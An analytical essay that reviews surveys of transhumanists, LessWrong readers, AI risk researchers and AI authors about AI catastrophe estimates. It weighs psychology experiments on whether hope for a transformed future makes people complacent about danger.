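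The cataclysm question was asked again with the deadline moved to 2050. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) compared the answers of people who supported singularitarianism, the movement built around the expectation of a singularity, with those of other respondents. Among supporters, 52 percent agreed that emerging technologies would cause cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 percent of the others. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance in a random sample of 400. Still, this was the survey's closest description of a singularity, and nearly half the supporters rejected it while almost a third of the others accepted it. Hughes admitted that he could not tell exactly what the supporters had in mind.

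Hughes added that supporters of singularitarianism do not necessarily think the singularity will be good, because some are sure that every version except their preferred one would be a disaster. Yudkowsky held roughly this view in 2004, so it would be correct to count him both as a hopeful supporter and as someone who expected catastrophe by default. Hughes was writing about support for the movement, not the 2008 result, but the same doubt applies to anyone who ticked "cataclysmic".

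A little under half of the 2013 respondents supported singularitarianism, so about 41 percent of the whole sample must have agreed with the statement. The increase from "almost a third" in 2007 may not mean that transhumanists had come to expect more upheaval, because the later question allowed ten more years and went to a different audience. According to Hughes, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board, and pushed out the left. He was on the losing side, so his account of their motives may be unfair, but the people reading his institute's website four years later probably differed from the association's old membership.

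The 2013 survey also came closest to asking directly about concern. Hughes writes, without giving percentages, that every constituency in the institute's audience wanted it to give higher priority to reducing global catastrophic risks. "Higher" is relative to what the institute was already doing, and it is easy to ask for more work on something if nobody asks what should get less. Global catastrophic risks also include pandemics and nuclear war, not just AI. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who want radical life extension dismiss catastrophic risks, since many of these respondents wanted both life extension and more work on reducing those risks.

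People can ask an institute to do more without doing anything themselves. In 2012 Hughes had in effect accused singularitarians of complacency in action, finding it puzzling that so few of those who thought AI likely to turn on humanity had done more than "contribute a couple of dollars" to research on friendly AI. He gave no figures for donations. In the published survey results, 27 percent of technoprogressives belonged to a party and 18 percent supported SENS, a project against ageing, but the results don't give the number who contributed time or money to reduce any risk.

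### Differences by politics

These organisations would be useful for separating the effect of politics from that of hope, because their members had similar hopes but very different politics. In *Politics of the WTA*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Hughes (2006) answered critics who had called the association socialist. By his count, 22 percent of respondents in 2005 were libertarians of some kind, 17 percent were socialists, 21 percent were other progressives and 12 percent were not political. Libertarians were therefore far from the majority they had been among the early Extropians.

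Hughes later wrote that left-wing transhumanists outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one in his surveys. The 2005 figures in his table are 38 percent and 24 percent, or about 1.6 to one. The ratio reaches two to one only if the libertarian total excludes the 7 percent who chose "European Liberal," whom he had counted as libertarians in 2006. The claim may be true of 2007, when 16 percent called themselves technoprogressive. In the Terasem survey, 54 percent were liberals, socialists or Marxists, and 27 percent were libertarians.

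A single political label can also hide differences between people's cultural and economic views. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) asked its 120 members about each separately. On culture, 51 percent were progressive and 7 percent conservative, but on economics, 21 percent were progressive and 35 percent conservative. A test of whether dislike of regulation lowers concern about AI would need the economic answers.

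None of the published results compares libertarians' and socialists' estimates of any danger. The closest result is on support for singularitarianism. Hughes says the movement has a natural affinity with libertarians, but in his 2013 data 58 percent of radical leftists supported it, compared with 45 percent of everyone else. He suggests that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order has a long history on the revolutionary left. But every leftist in the sample who was not a transhumanist was indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism. He did not report a figure for libertarians.

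Hughes, like Torres, describes people who are unworried by global warming because they expect future machines to solve it. His examples are the investor Peter Thiel and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. IEET's figures allow a check on less famous people. Among technoprogressives, 63 percent supported singularitarianism and more than 80 percent supported environmentalism. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, at least 43 percent must have supported both:

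63 + 80 − 100 = 43

So at least two-thirds of the technoprogressives who favoured singularitarianism were also environmentalists. They were left-leaning and might have supported environmentalism whatever they thought about AI, and people can support a cause while expecting AI to take care of it. But the attitude Hughes describes was evidently not typical of them.

### Hope and upheaval in the same people

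The same calculation applies to the World Transhumanist Association. In 2005, 92 percent of respondents thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent. In 2007, about 32 percent expected a cataclysmic change. If support for enhancement had stayed the same, at least 24 percent both wanted the enhancement and expected the change, which is at least three-quarters of those who expected it. Expecting technology to cause upheaval was therefore compatible with wanting more of it, among ordinary members as well as famous ones.

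It is unknown how far this applies to members who didn't respond. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2013 Member Survey Results Summary* (2014) is unusual in stating how many people could have answered. Of 379 members, 96 did, or 25 percent. If the 2007 survey had a similar response rate, the share of all members expecting a cataclysm could have been from 8 to 83 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but people with strong feelings about the future may well have been more likely to respond.

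Organisations that repeated their surveys did not track individual respondents, so the results cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. IEET's *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, for example, found technoprogressives a little more radical and much less "liberal" than in 2013, but this may be because liberals had stopped calling themselves technoprogressives.

The published results of these surveys don't include respondents' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a disaster, so nobody can tell whether they underestimated it. The Terasem answers could provide a crude test of whether optimism was linked to predictions. In that survey, 29 percent of respondents described themselves as optimists and 3 percent as pessimists. If optimism were unrelated to predictions, about nine of the roughly 30 people who predicted extinction should have been optimists. A count of one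 or two would suggest a link, but with so few people, only a strong link would be detectable.

Even a clear correlation between wanting a transformed future and being less afraid of it would not show which causes the other. Pellissier asked those who did not want immortality to give their reasons, and IEET published the comments. Most are about boredom, overpopulation or wanting the option to die, but one respondent wrote, "I do not think that the future will be a nice place." Fear had apparently weakened that person's wish for a long life. If many people are like this, those who still want the transformed future will tend to be less afraid, even if wanting it does not reduce anyone's fear.

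## Surveys of rationalists and AI risk researchers

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong readers since 2009, and it includes the kind of probability estimates that the transhumanist surveys lacked. Respondents estimate how likely it is that someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000, and how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90 percent of people. The first answer shows whether people think a very long life is possible, but not whether they want one. Comparing the two answers can still show whether the more hopeful readers expect less danger.

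### Who answers the census

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran the first LessWrong census, which got 166 replies. According to *2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023), turnout rose to 1,090 in 2011 and 3,083 in 2016, then fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Turnout may have peaked in 2016 partly because the organisers aimed that year's census at the LessWrong "diaspora", which included people who had moved to related sites. Screwtape, a pseudonymous organiser of rationalist meetups, later revived the census and got 186 replies for 2022 and 558 for 2023.

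The newest published results are for 2024. Screwtape planned to write up the 2025 results in late January 2026 (*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, 2025), but LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, still listed none in June.

The census is a repeated cross-section rather than a panel, because mostly different people answer each time. In 2023, 64.6 percent of respondents had taken no earlier census. Even if all the others had taken the 2016 census, they would make up only 7 percent of its respondents.

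The census also misses some committed members. In 2012 Alexander found that several friends closely involved in the community had not heard of it, because they went to meetups or used a chat channel and seldom looked at the website. By 2023 Screwtape was advertising more widely, and about a quarter of respondents found the census somewhere other than LessWrong, mostly on the chat service Discord.

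### What early readers thought most dangerous

By 2011 Yudkowsky had been warning for years that a badly designed AI could wipe out humanity, but most of his readers thought another catastrophe was more likely. *2011 Survey Results* (Alexander, 2011) reports that 17.8 percent of respondents chose an engineered pandemic as the likeliest catastrophe, while 16.5 percent chose unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. Another 8.2 percent chose a natural pandemic. In 2012 engineered pandemics rose to 23 percent and unfriendly AI fell to 13.5 percent, behind environmental collapse. These three ranked in the same order in 2013.

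These respondents read a site that Yudkowsky had founded, and nearly a quarter of those surveyed in 2011 said they had read almost all of the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning. The counterexample argument relies on founders and leaders who became alarmed about AI, but most of the people around them evidently did not rank the dangers as they did.

But the question may understate how worried readers were about AI. In 2012, respondents had to choose the one disaster most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, so a close second choice did not count. Respondents to the Terasem survey apparently also chose only one. Many readers also thought superhuman AI was a long way off. In 2011 the median date for the singularity was 2080, and a quarter of those who gave a date chose 2150 or later. People who expected it after 2100 had little reason to choose AI, however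 dangerous they thought it would eventually be.

More committed readers were closer to Yudkowsky's view. One participant in the discussion of the 2011 results measured commitment by combining how long people had been in the community, how much of the Sequences they had read, and how many points other users had given their posts. Among 822 respondents, the more committed thought a catastrophe more likely, expected the singularity sooner, and were more likely to name AI as the main danger. The essays may have persuaded them, or unworried readers may have dropped out, as in Trammell's model.

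The same analysis found that committed readers were more likely to have signed up for cryonics, though they gave it a lower chance of working. A person's actions can therefore suggest more hope than their estimates do. Andy McKenzie's 2024 analysis, listed in LessWrong's index, found that people's interest in pursuing cryonics was only weakly associated with how likely they thought it was to work. Their interest may also depend on how much they want to live and how unpleasant they find the idea, so one person may pay for a 5 percent chance while another refuses a 50 percent chance.

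### The 2023 answers and a misleading label

In the 2023 results, the median respondent put the chance of a global catastrophe before 2100 at 35 percent. The results list a median of 65 percent under the label "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", which is misleading because the question asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe. The 35 percent figure isn't a p(doom) for AI, because it includes pandemics, nuclear war and everything else that could kill more than 90 percent of people. It also leaves out a future in which AI takes control and lets people live.

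Two people who had just taken the census warned that someone skimming it could easily answer the opposite question. The number who did is unknown. If everyone believed the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 80 percent, but a tenth misread the question and wrote 20, the mean would fall to 74 while the median stayed at 80. The medians are therefore safer to use than the means.

The medians for several years show an interesting pattern. In the table, the chance of catastrophe is 100 percent minus the median answer.

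| Census | Someone now alive will reach 1,000 (median) | Catastrophe by 2100 (median) | Signed up for cryonics | Work or study in AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2011 | 10% | 20% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 2012 | 10% | 20% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 2013 | 10% | 20% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 25% | 30% | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 20% | 35% | 4.6% | 15.6% |

Between 2013 and 2023 the typical respondent became both more hopeful about life extension and more worried about catastrophe. If hope for a transformed future simply replaced fear, we would expect worry to fall as hope rose. But a rise in both does not show that hope is harmless, because something else may have increased worry by more than hope reduced it.

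One likely cause is that people came to expect powerful AI much sooner. The median predicted date for the singularity was 2089 in 2013, 2043 in 2022 and 2040 in 2023. An AI that arrives in 2040 could find a cure for ageing while most of today's adults are still alive, and it would also have 60 years to cause a catastrophe before 2100. Shorter timelines would therefore raise both estimates, even if people's hopes had no effect on their sense of danger.

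The mix of respondents had changed too. The share who worked or studied in AI was about five times as high in 2023 as in 2013. The share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rose from about 26 percent to 38 percent, and in 2011 the more committed readers were already more worried than the rest. Screwtape suspected that the small censuses attracted people unusually keen on the site. If so, part of the apparent rise in worry happened because casual readers stopped answering.

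Even in 2023, the respondents were far from unanimous about the danger. At least a quarter of those who answered extra political questions agreed that claims of an approaching end of the world are always exaggerated. About a fifth gave 4 or lower out of 10 when asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had come to publish so much about AI alignment.

The cryonics figures barely changed over the period. In 2023, 4.6 percent of respondents had signed up or were completing the paperwork. Another 21.5 percent said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it, and 7.6 percent would have liked to but could not where they lived. For every person who had acted on this hope, about six others said they shared it. Most people who want to live longer apparently put off the forms, so we should be careful about accusing someone of complacency because they have done nothing about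 AI. They may believe in the danger and be just as slow to act on it.

Donations suggest that a few respondents were not complacent. In 2012 respondents reported giving an average of $309 in a year to Yudkowsky's institute and a related organisation that taught reasoning, compared with $13 to charities working against ageing. For each of these two causes, at least three-quarters of respondents gave nothing, so a few large donors gave most of the money. Their motives are also uncertain. The institute hoped to make superhuman AI safe so that people could enjoy its benefits, and a donor who cared only about immortality might have thought this the best way to achieve it.

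### Whether hopeful respondents expected less danger

Testing whether hope goes with calm in individual people requires comparing each person's answers to the two questions, which the organisers did in 2013. They calculated about 800 correlations between numerical answers and published those that would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Among 1,513 people, the correlation between the life-extension estimate and "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)" was −0.109.

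A high answer to the global catastrophe item means someone expects humanity to *avoid* catastrophe, so the negative correlation means that people who thought extreme life extension more likely were slightly more worried about catastrophe. The organisers thought it meant the opposite, apparently because their own label misled them, and found the result odd.

The correlation is weak, with the two estimates sharing only about 1 percent of their variation. On average, respondents who gave life extension a 60 percent chance put the chance of avoiding catastrophe about 4 percentage points lower than those who gave life extension a 10 percent chance. With this many respondents, the margin of error on the correlation is about plus or minus 0.05, so the correlation is unlikely to be zero, but this is far from enough to show that hope makes people vigilant.

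It is still better evidence than a comparison of the two camps, because hope varied widely among these respondents. A quarter gave life extension a chance of 2 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 50 percent or more. If believing in a transformed future strongly reduced people's sense of danger, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

If some of the obvious objections are right, the true link is stronger than the measured one. Random misreadings of the catastrophe item would weaken the correlation, and would reverse its sign only if more than half of the respondents misread the item. People who expect a catastrophe also have a reason to doubt that anyone will live to 1,000, since most people would be dead. That would push the correlation in the positive direction, unless respondents set catastrophe aside when they estimated the chance of a very long life.

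Selection bias is harder to dismiss. If people who were both hopeful and worried were especially likely to read LessWrong, its readers could show this correlation even if the two traits were unrelated among everyone else.

A general readiness to believe strange things could also produce the link between taking life extension seriously and expecting catastrophe. Respondents who took life extension seriously were more likely to think that we live in a computer simulation (a correlation of 0.253), and those who believed in the simulation tended to see a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe (−0.103). Adjusting for belief in the simulation leaves a correlation of about −0.09 between life extension and avoiding catastrophe, so that belief explains only a little of the link. But one question about simulations is a crude measure of readiness to believe strange things, and a better measure might explain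 more.

Belief in rapid progress is a less promising explanation. The census covered the "great stagnation", the claim that technological and economic progress has slowed. People who believed it gave lower estimates for both life extension (a correlation of −0.111) and avoiding catastrophe (−0.110). If views on stagnation were the only link between the two estimates, the correlation between them would be slightly positive.

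Sex could be another common cause, but it could explain little of the correlation because only about one respondent in ten was a woman. In 2011 men gave life extension an average chance of 24.7 percent and women 9.2 percent.

The result also did not extend to cryonics. Estimates for cryonics and life extension were strongly correlated (0.489), but no correlation between cryonics and catastrophe met the organisers' threshold. With about 1,500 respondents, any such correlation must have been smaller than roughly 0.085 in either direction. So in the 2013 data, respondents who were more hopeful about life extension were slightly more worried about catastrophe, while those who were more hopeful about cryonics were neither much more nor much less worried. Both results count against a strong tendency towards complacency among these readers, but they don't rule out a weak one.

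The catastrophe question covers every kind of disaster, and someone could be complacent about AI but alarmed about pandemics. About nine in ten of the 2013 respondents let the organisers publish their answers, so a researcher could compare everyone else with the 233 people who named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. If hope makes people discount the risk from AI in particular, those 233 should have given lower estimates for life extension. A difference of about seven percentage points would probably show up in a sample of this size.

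Alexander also surveys the readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and these samples are larger. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981 respondents and *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975, of whom about 5,500 each time agreed to let him publish their answers. A correlation calculated from 5,500 people would have about half the margin of error of the one from 2013. But nearly half of the people who took the 2022 LessWrong census had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey, so agreement between the two communities' surveys would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

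### What AI risk researchers expect

Surveys of people who study the danger professionally, and who might be expected to give better estimates, are small and cover different questions. In 2020 Sam Clarke and colleagues asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of AI catastrophe were most likely, assuming one had occurred, and 75 replied. A respondent who thought catastrophe had a 1 percent chance and one who thought it had a 90 percent chance could therefore have given the same answers. The survey is useful for deciding which dangers to study, but it can't be used to estimate p(doom).

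The next year Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on the long-term effects of AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety, and how likely the same loss was because AI systems had not done what the people who deployed them intended. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a median of 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second. The means were about 30 and 40 percent.

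Bensinger decided to run the survey after an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had criticised an analysis for giving some AI dangers a low probability. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a disastrous failure to solve the technical problems above 10 percent. A reader praised him for publishing the results even though they did not fully fit this prediction. The mismatch makes it less likely that he shaped the survey to win the argument. But no respondent named DeepMind, one of the five organisations, as their employer.

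The most recent figures come from a February 2026 summit of people who work on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent.

The medians of 20, 30 and 25 percent answer different questions, so their closeness doesn't show that the respondents agreed. If people lived comfortably on Earth for a million years while machines they did not control occupied the rest of the galaxy, Bensinger's respondents could count that as a drastic loss, and those at the summit might count it as permanent disempowerment. In the LessWrong census it would count as success, since nobody had died. The summit question, as published, was also about extinction or disempowerment in general, so a respondent could include engineered viruses.

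Under Bensinger's wording, respondents judge whether the future will be drastically worse than it could have been, which depends on how good they think it could have been. A comfortable but confined future would be a catastrophe to someone who hopes for trillions of people living for thousands of years, but a fairly good result to someone who never expected more than a slightly better version of the present. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore give very different answers, and the more hopeful one would appear more worried. That difference would come from the definition rather than from how either person weighs evidence.

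Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the survey, a reader who kept a database of such estimates found Bensinger's results notably higher than those of Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord. Carlsmith considered only one type of catastrophe and only the years before 2070, while Ord considered the next hundred years. The reader warned that most of these figures were not directly comparable, because people define the event differently and attach different conditions.

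Non-response adds more uncertainty. In Bensinger's survey, 73 of the 117 people did not reply. If they would have averaged 10 percent on the first question, the mean for the whole group would fall from 30 percent to about 17.5 percent. If the most worried people were too busy or discouraged to reply, the true mean would be higher than 30 percent. The summit figures may also be skewed because respondents could keep their answers private, and someone with an unusually high or low estimate might not want colleagues or journalists to see it.

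Even if everyone had responded, these surveys could not show how much of the researchers' worry came from studying the danger and how much had led them to study it.

### Why the gap with AI authors does not measure hope

AI researchers in general are much less worried. Among those Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, a fifth of the figure from the summit. The gap alone does not show that hope for their own technology has made AI researchers complacent.

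The size of the gap depends partly on whether one compares means or medians. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, the median was again 5 percent, but the mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures. The summit's mean of 34 percent is about twice that mean, while its median is five times the survey's median.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. The median estimate was 5 percent for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10 percent for the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Naming a cause apparently doubled the median by making the outcome easier to imagine.

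Fewer than one in six of the AI authors who received an invitation took part. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The reader accepted that Grace and colleagues had taken steps to reduce this problem. If the objection is right, AI authors as a whole are less worried than the survey suggests. The reverse is also possible, if worried researchers were more reluctant to help forecast a technology they distrust.

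The figure is hard to check against other recent surveys. Chalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked Effective Altruism Forum readers for newer ones with similar results, because the two others Chalk knew of dated from 2022. Part of the gap may come from timing, since AI changed a great deal between the autumn of 2023, when the AI authors replied, and February 2026, when the other group was surveyed.

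The two groups expected AI to advance at very different speeds. The median respondent at the summit gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033. Grace and colleagues asked AI authors when machines would be able to do *every* occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2116. Some of this difference comes from the last tenth of jobs, which may be the hardest to automate. Some also comes from wording, since the same AI authors gave a date of 2047 when the question was about tasks instead of occupations. But anyone who doubts that such machines will exist this century has a reason other than hope to give a low chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100.

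Selection by concern could produce the whole gap without anyone changing their mind or letting a wish affect their judgement. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 800 put the risk at 5 percent and 200 put it at 25 percent. If 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second go into AI risk research, the new field will have eight people who say 5 percent and 20 who say 25. Its median will be 25 percent, compared with 5 percent among all 1,000 researchers. These are the medians from the summit and from Grace and colleagues.

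It is also unclear which group is more hopeful. Someone who believes that hope breeds complacency could argue that AI authors, the calmer group, are more hopeful because they have built careers on the technology and presumably want it to succeed. Someone who believes the opposite could reply that AI authors are less hopeful, because many AI risk researchers come from communities where people discuss living for centuries and settling the galaxy, while a typical AI author may hope only for better software and a few medical advances. The published results give each group's estimates of the danger but no comparable measure of what its members want, so the gap between those estimates supports both views equally well.

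## Tests that could isolate the effect of hope

A researcher could test the effect of hope by tossing a coin for each participant and raising the hopes of those who get heads. Anxious people, libertarians and people with worried friends would then be about equally common in both groups, so any later difference in the groups' sense of danger would have to come from what the researcher did or from chance. Nobody seems to have tried this with accelerationists and risk advocates, but psychologists have run similar experiments with students, using power stations and card games.

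### Praise for a technology and fear of it

People tend to think that the more beneficial a technology is, the less dangerous it is. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to go together, because governments ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suggested in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both risk and benefit from one general feeling about a technology. If so, hearing that AI will cure diseases could make someone think it less likely to kill everyone, although the cures have no bearing on whether people could control it.

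To test the idea, they asked just over 200 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read short texts and rated everything again. Each text described only the risks or only the benefits, as either high or low. Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had not mentioned benefits.

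Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. Only half of the 657 readings moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

The main result held up in a much larger replication. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, gave the same texts to 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that each text did not mention.

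| Text | Change in the other rating |
|---|---:|
| Benefits are high | Risk: −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk: −0.14 |
| Risk is high | Benefits: −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefits: +0.74 |

Praising a technology's benefits made it seem safer, as the complacency argument would predict, but playing down the benefits did not make it seem more dangerous. None of these groups read an irrelevant text, so some of the change may have come from rating the same things twice. Comparing the two groups who read about benefits avoids this problem. Their changes in perceived risk differed by 0.48 points, about a twentieth of the scale's range.

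Bad news about risk also lowered perceived benefits more than good news about benefits lowered perceived risk. The texts may not have been equally forceful, but fear may well weaken hope, as it apparently did for one respondent to the Terasem survey.

Efendić and colleagues point out that neither experiment showed that feelings caused the changes. Readers of the text praising nuclear power were told that it already produced a substantial share of American electricity, and they could sensibly infer that something so widely used must be tolerably safe. Nobody can draw that inference about superhuman AI, which has no record of use, so the effect might be smaller for AI.

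Recent experiments on AI have looked more at fear. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's benefits, its present harms or the catastrophe it might cause. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. A few sentences can evidently raise people's fear of AI, but the experiments do not show whether hope would lower it.

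### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

Someone can learn that a technology is useful without wanting it very much. Other psychologists have therefore varied how much people want an outcome. Before the American election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, warn that such figures don't prove wishful thinking. Voters may have known things about a candidate that made them both like him and expect him to win, or they may have come to support whoever was ahead. Their review therefore includes only experiments in which researchers made an outcome desirable, usually by attaching a prize to it.

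In the first of these, published in 1951, children drew cards from packs in which one card in ten was a picture. Almost half expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them a point. Adults playing the same game were much less biased. Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. If half of people would predict an event they didn't want, about 69 percent would predict it if they did want it.

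When researchers asked how *likely* an outcome was, the effect disappeared. Across nine samples, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) ran five further experiments and found support for an explanation they call biased guessing. A person who has to say "red" or "black" and has no reason to think either more likely picks the one that pays, without believing it is more probable.

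This counts somewhat against the complacency argument, since p(doom) is a judgement of likelihood. But people who know how many red cards are in a pack can work out the chance of drawing one, so their wishes are unlikely to affect their answer much. The risk from AI can't be calculated this way. In five experiments on contests and other events without a known probability, the review found a small average effect of 0.20 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 58 percent of the people who want an outcome would think it more likely than the average person who doesn't want it does.

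Those five experiments had mixed results. In two of them, people assigned to a darts team rated its chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects such as fast food and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, with no bias overall. In another contest, participants would get $15 if a particular competitor won. The prize affected their estimates only when they had first seen the result of a trial round.

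That last result fits an older idea the review discusses, that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a reasonable justification for it. They are also more careful when they expect someone to check their answer. Both points suggest that wishes could affect p(doom) estimates more than predictions in card games, because the evidence about AI is ambiguous enough to justify many conclusions and forecasters face no penalty for wrongly predicting survival, as on Metaculus.

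Krizan and Windschitl left out events that the participants could influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to think that wanting to win improves her chances. An engineer who hopes for safe AI and spends ten years working on it may likewise have some reason for optimism. The experiments on wishful thinking cannot show how much optimism would be too much in such cases.

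### Optimism that comes from arithmetic

Psychologists may not have settled whether people are unrealistically optimistic, although many books report that they are. Most of the evidence comes from asking people to compare their own risk of some misfortune with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The average answer is usually below zero. Since a whole population cannot be at less than average risk, researchers concluded that people were fooling themselves.

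Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias could produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain the problem with lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in Britain get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6 percent who will get the disease circle +3, and the others cautiously circle −1. The average is:

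0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

The group looks optimistic even though every member knows the truth. To balance the others, the unlucky minority would have to circle a number above 15, but the scale has no number that high. Small samples make the group look even more optimistic because they usually include too few unlucky people. For rare *good* events, the same arithmetic makes unbiased people look pessimistic, and some studies have found that pattern.

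Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for these problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, participants overestimated the likelihood of severe misfortunes compared with neutral events. Defenders of the older research reply that the criticism is less damaging than it looks and does not apply to every measure of optimism.

Questions about p(doom) do not ask people to compare themselves with an average person, so this artefact cannot distort the answers. But because of the dispute, we can't assume that everyone is biased towards optimism and treat accelerationists as an example. If severe outcomes seem more probable because they are severe, the bias could even be on the risk advocates' side.

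### Hope and effort

Hope might also lead people to do less about a danger without changing how probable they think it is. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding studied this by having some participants read an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions and others read a more pessimistic one. The optimistic message left readers less motivated to help reduce emissions, apparently because they saw less risk and felt less distress.

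The result gives campaigners reason to doubt that hopeful messages always inspire people. It is weaker evidence of complacency, because news that emissions are under control is also evidence that the danger is smaller. The equivalent for AI would be a message that safety research is going well, but transhumanists mostly hope for the long lives and abundance that could follow if the danger passes. A message about those benefits would give readers no reason to think the danger is smaller, and might give them more reason to work against it.

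*Behaving Optimistically* separates the effect of wishes from the effect of evidence more cleanly. In each of its five studies, researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and measured how people prepared for it. The paper concludes that desirability can bias people's preparations as well as their stated expectations. But the participants could not affect the outcome, whereas most people who work on AI safety are trying to prevent a bad one.

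### From students to committed believers

The people in most of these experiments had little at stake and had probably never argued about the subject in public. Years of thought might protect committed people from the simplest version of the effect, since they have presumably had time to consider AI's risks and benefits separately. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, some students had about five seconds to judge each hazard and others had as long as they liked. Across 23 hazards, the average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others.

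But experience does not always cure wishful thinking. Massey and colleagues (2011) asked football fans to predict results during a season. In a summary quoted by Bownds (2011), they report that fans were as optimistic after four months of feedback as after four weeks, and that this optimism was related to how much fans wanted each outcome. The researchers thought that experience could help people tell likely wins from unlikely ones but also give them better excuses for favouring their own team.

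A better experiment would recruit members of both camps and randomly assign half of each to spend ten minutes writing about what they and their families would gain if AI went well. The others would write about something unrelated. Everyone would then judge whether unfamiliar arguments about AI were sound. Some arguments would be alarming and others reassuring, and half would contain a deliberate flaw. If hope makes people complacent, those who wrote about the benefits should miss more flaws in the reassuring arguments than the others do, and reject more of the alarming arguments that are sound.

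This would test people's reasoning without anyone having to know the true risk from AI. It would also reduce the problem that both camps already know the standard arguments and have replies ready. But ten minutes of writing may add very little to a hope that someone has had since the 1990s, so finding no effect would not prove much.

### What knowledge and worldview explain

Some people suspect others' motives because they cannot see how else informed people could disagree so much about AI. Another possible explanation is that the calmer people know less about the arguments. Field's survey of AI experts gives this explanation limited support. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less inclined to agree that we can always turn AI off (a correlation of −0.30, the survey's strongest link between knowledge and belief). The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very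 different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

The two answers share only 9 percent of their variation, the square of that correlation. Familiarity with the same term had almost no relation to whether experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (a correlation of 0.09). Field nevertheless describes the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern as strong. Knowledge of machine learning could also go with less concern. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields, a statistical method, were more likely to say that AI that outperforms humans was too far away to worry about (0.28).

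The survey found a clearer difference between people who *wanted* different things. Experts who thought we should build AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn AI off, while those who thought we should never build it gave 1.8. This difference may reflect wishful thinking, but it has the same weakness as the figures for Roosevelt and Hoover, since anyone who believes AI will have a reliable off switch has a good reason to want it sooner. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because only about eight people chose "never" and about nine in ten of those Field emailed did not reply.

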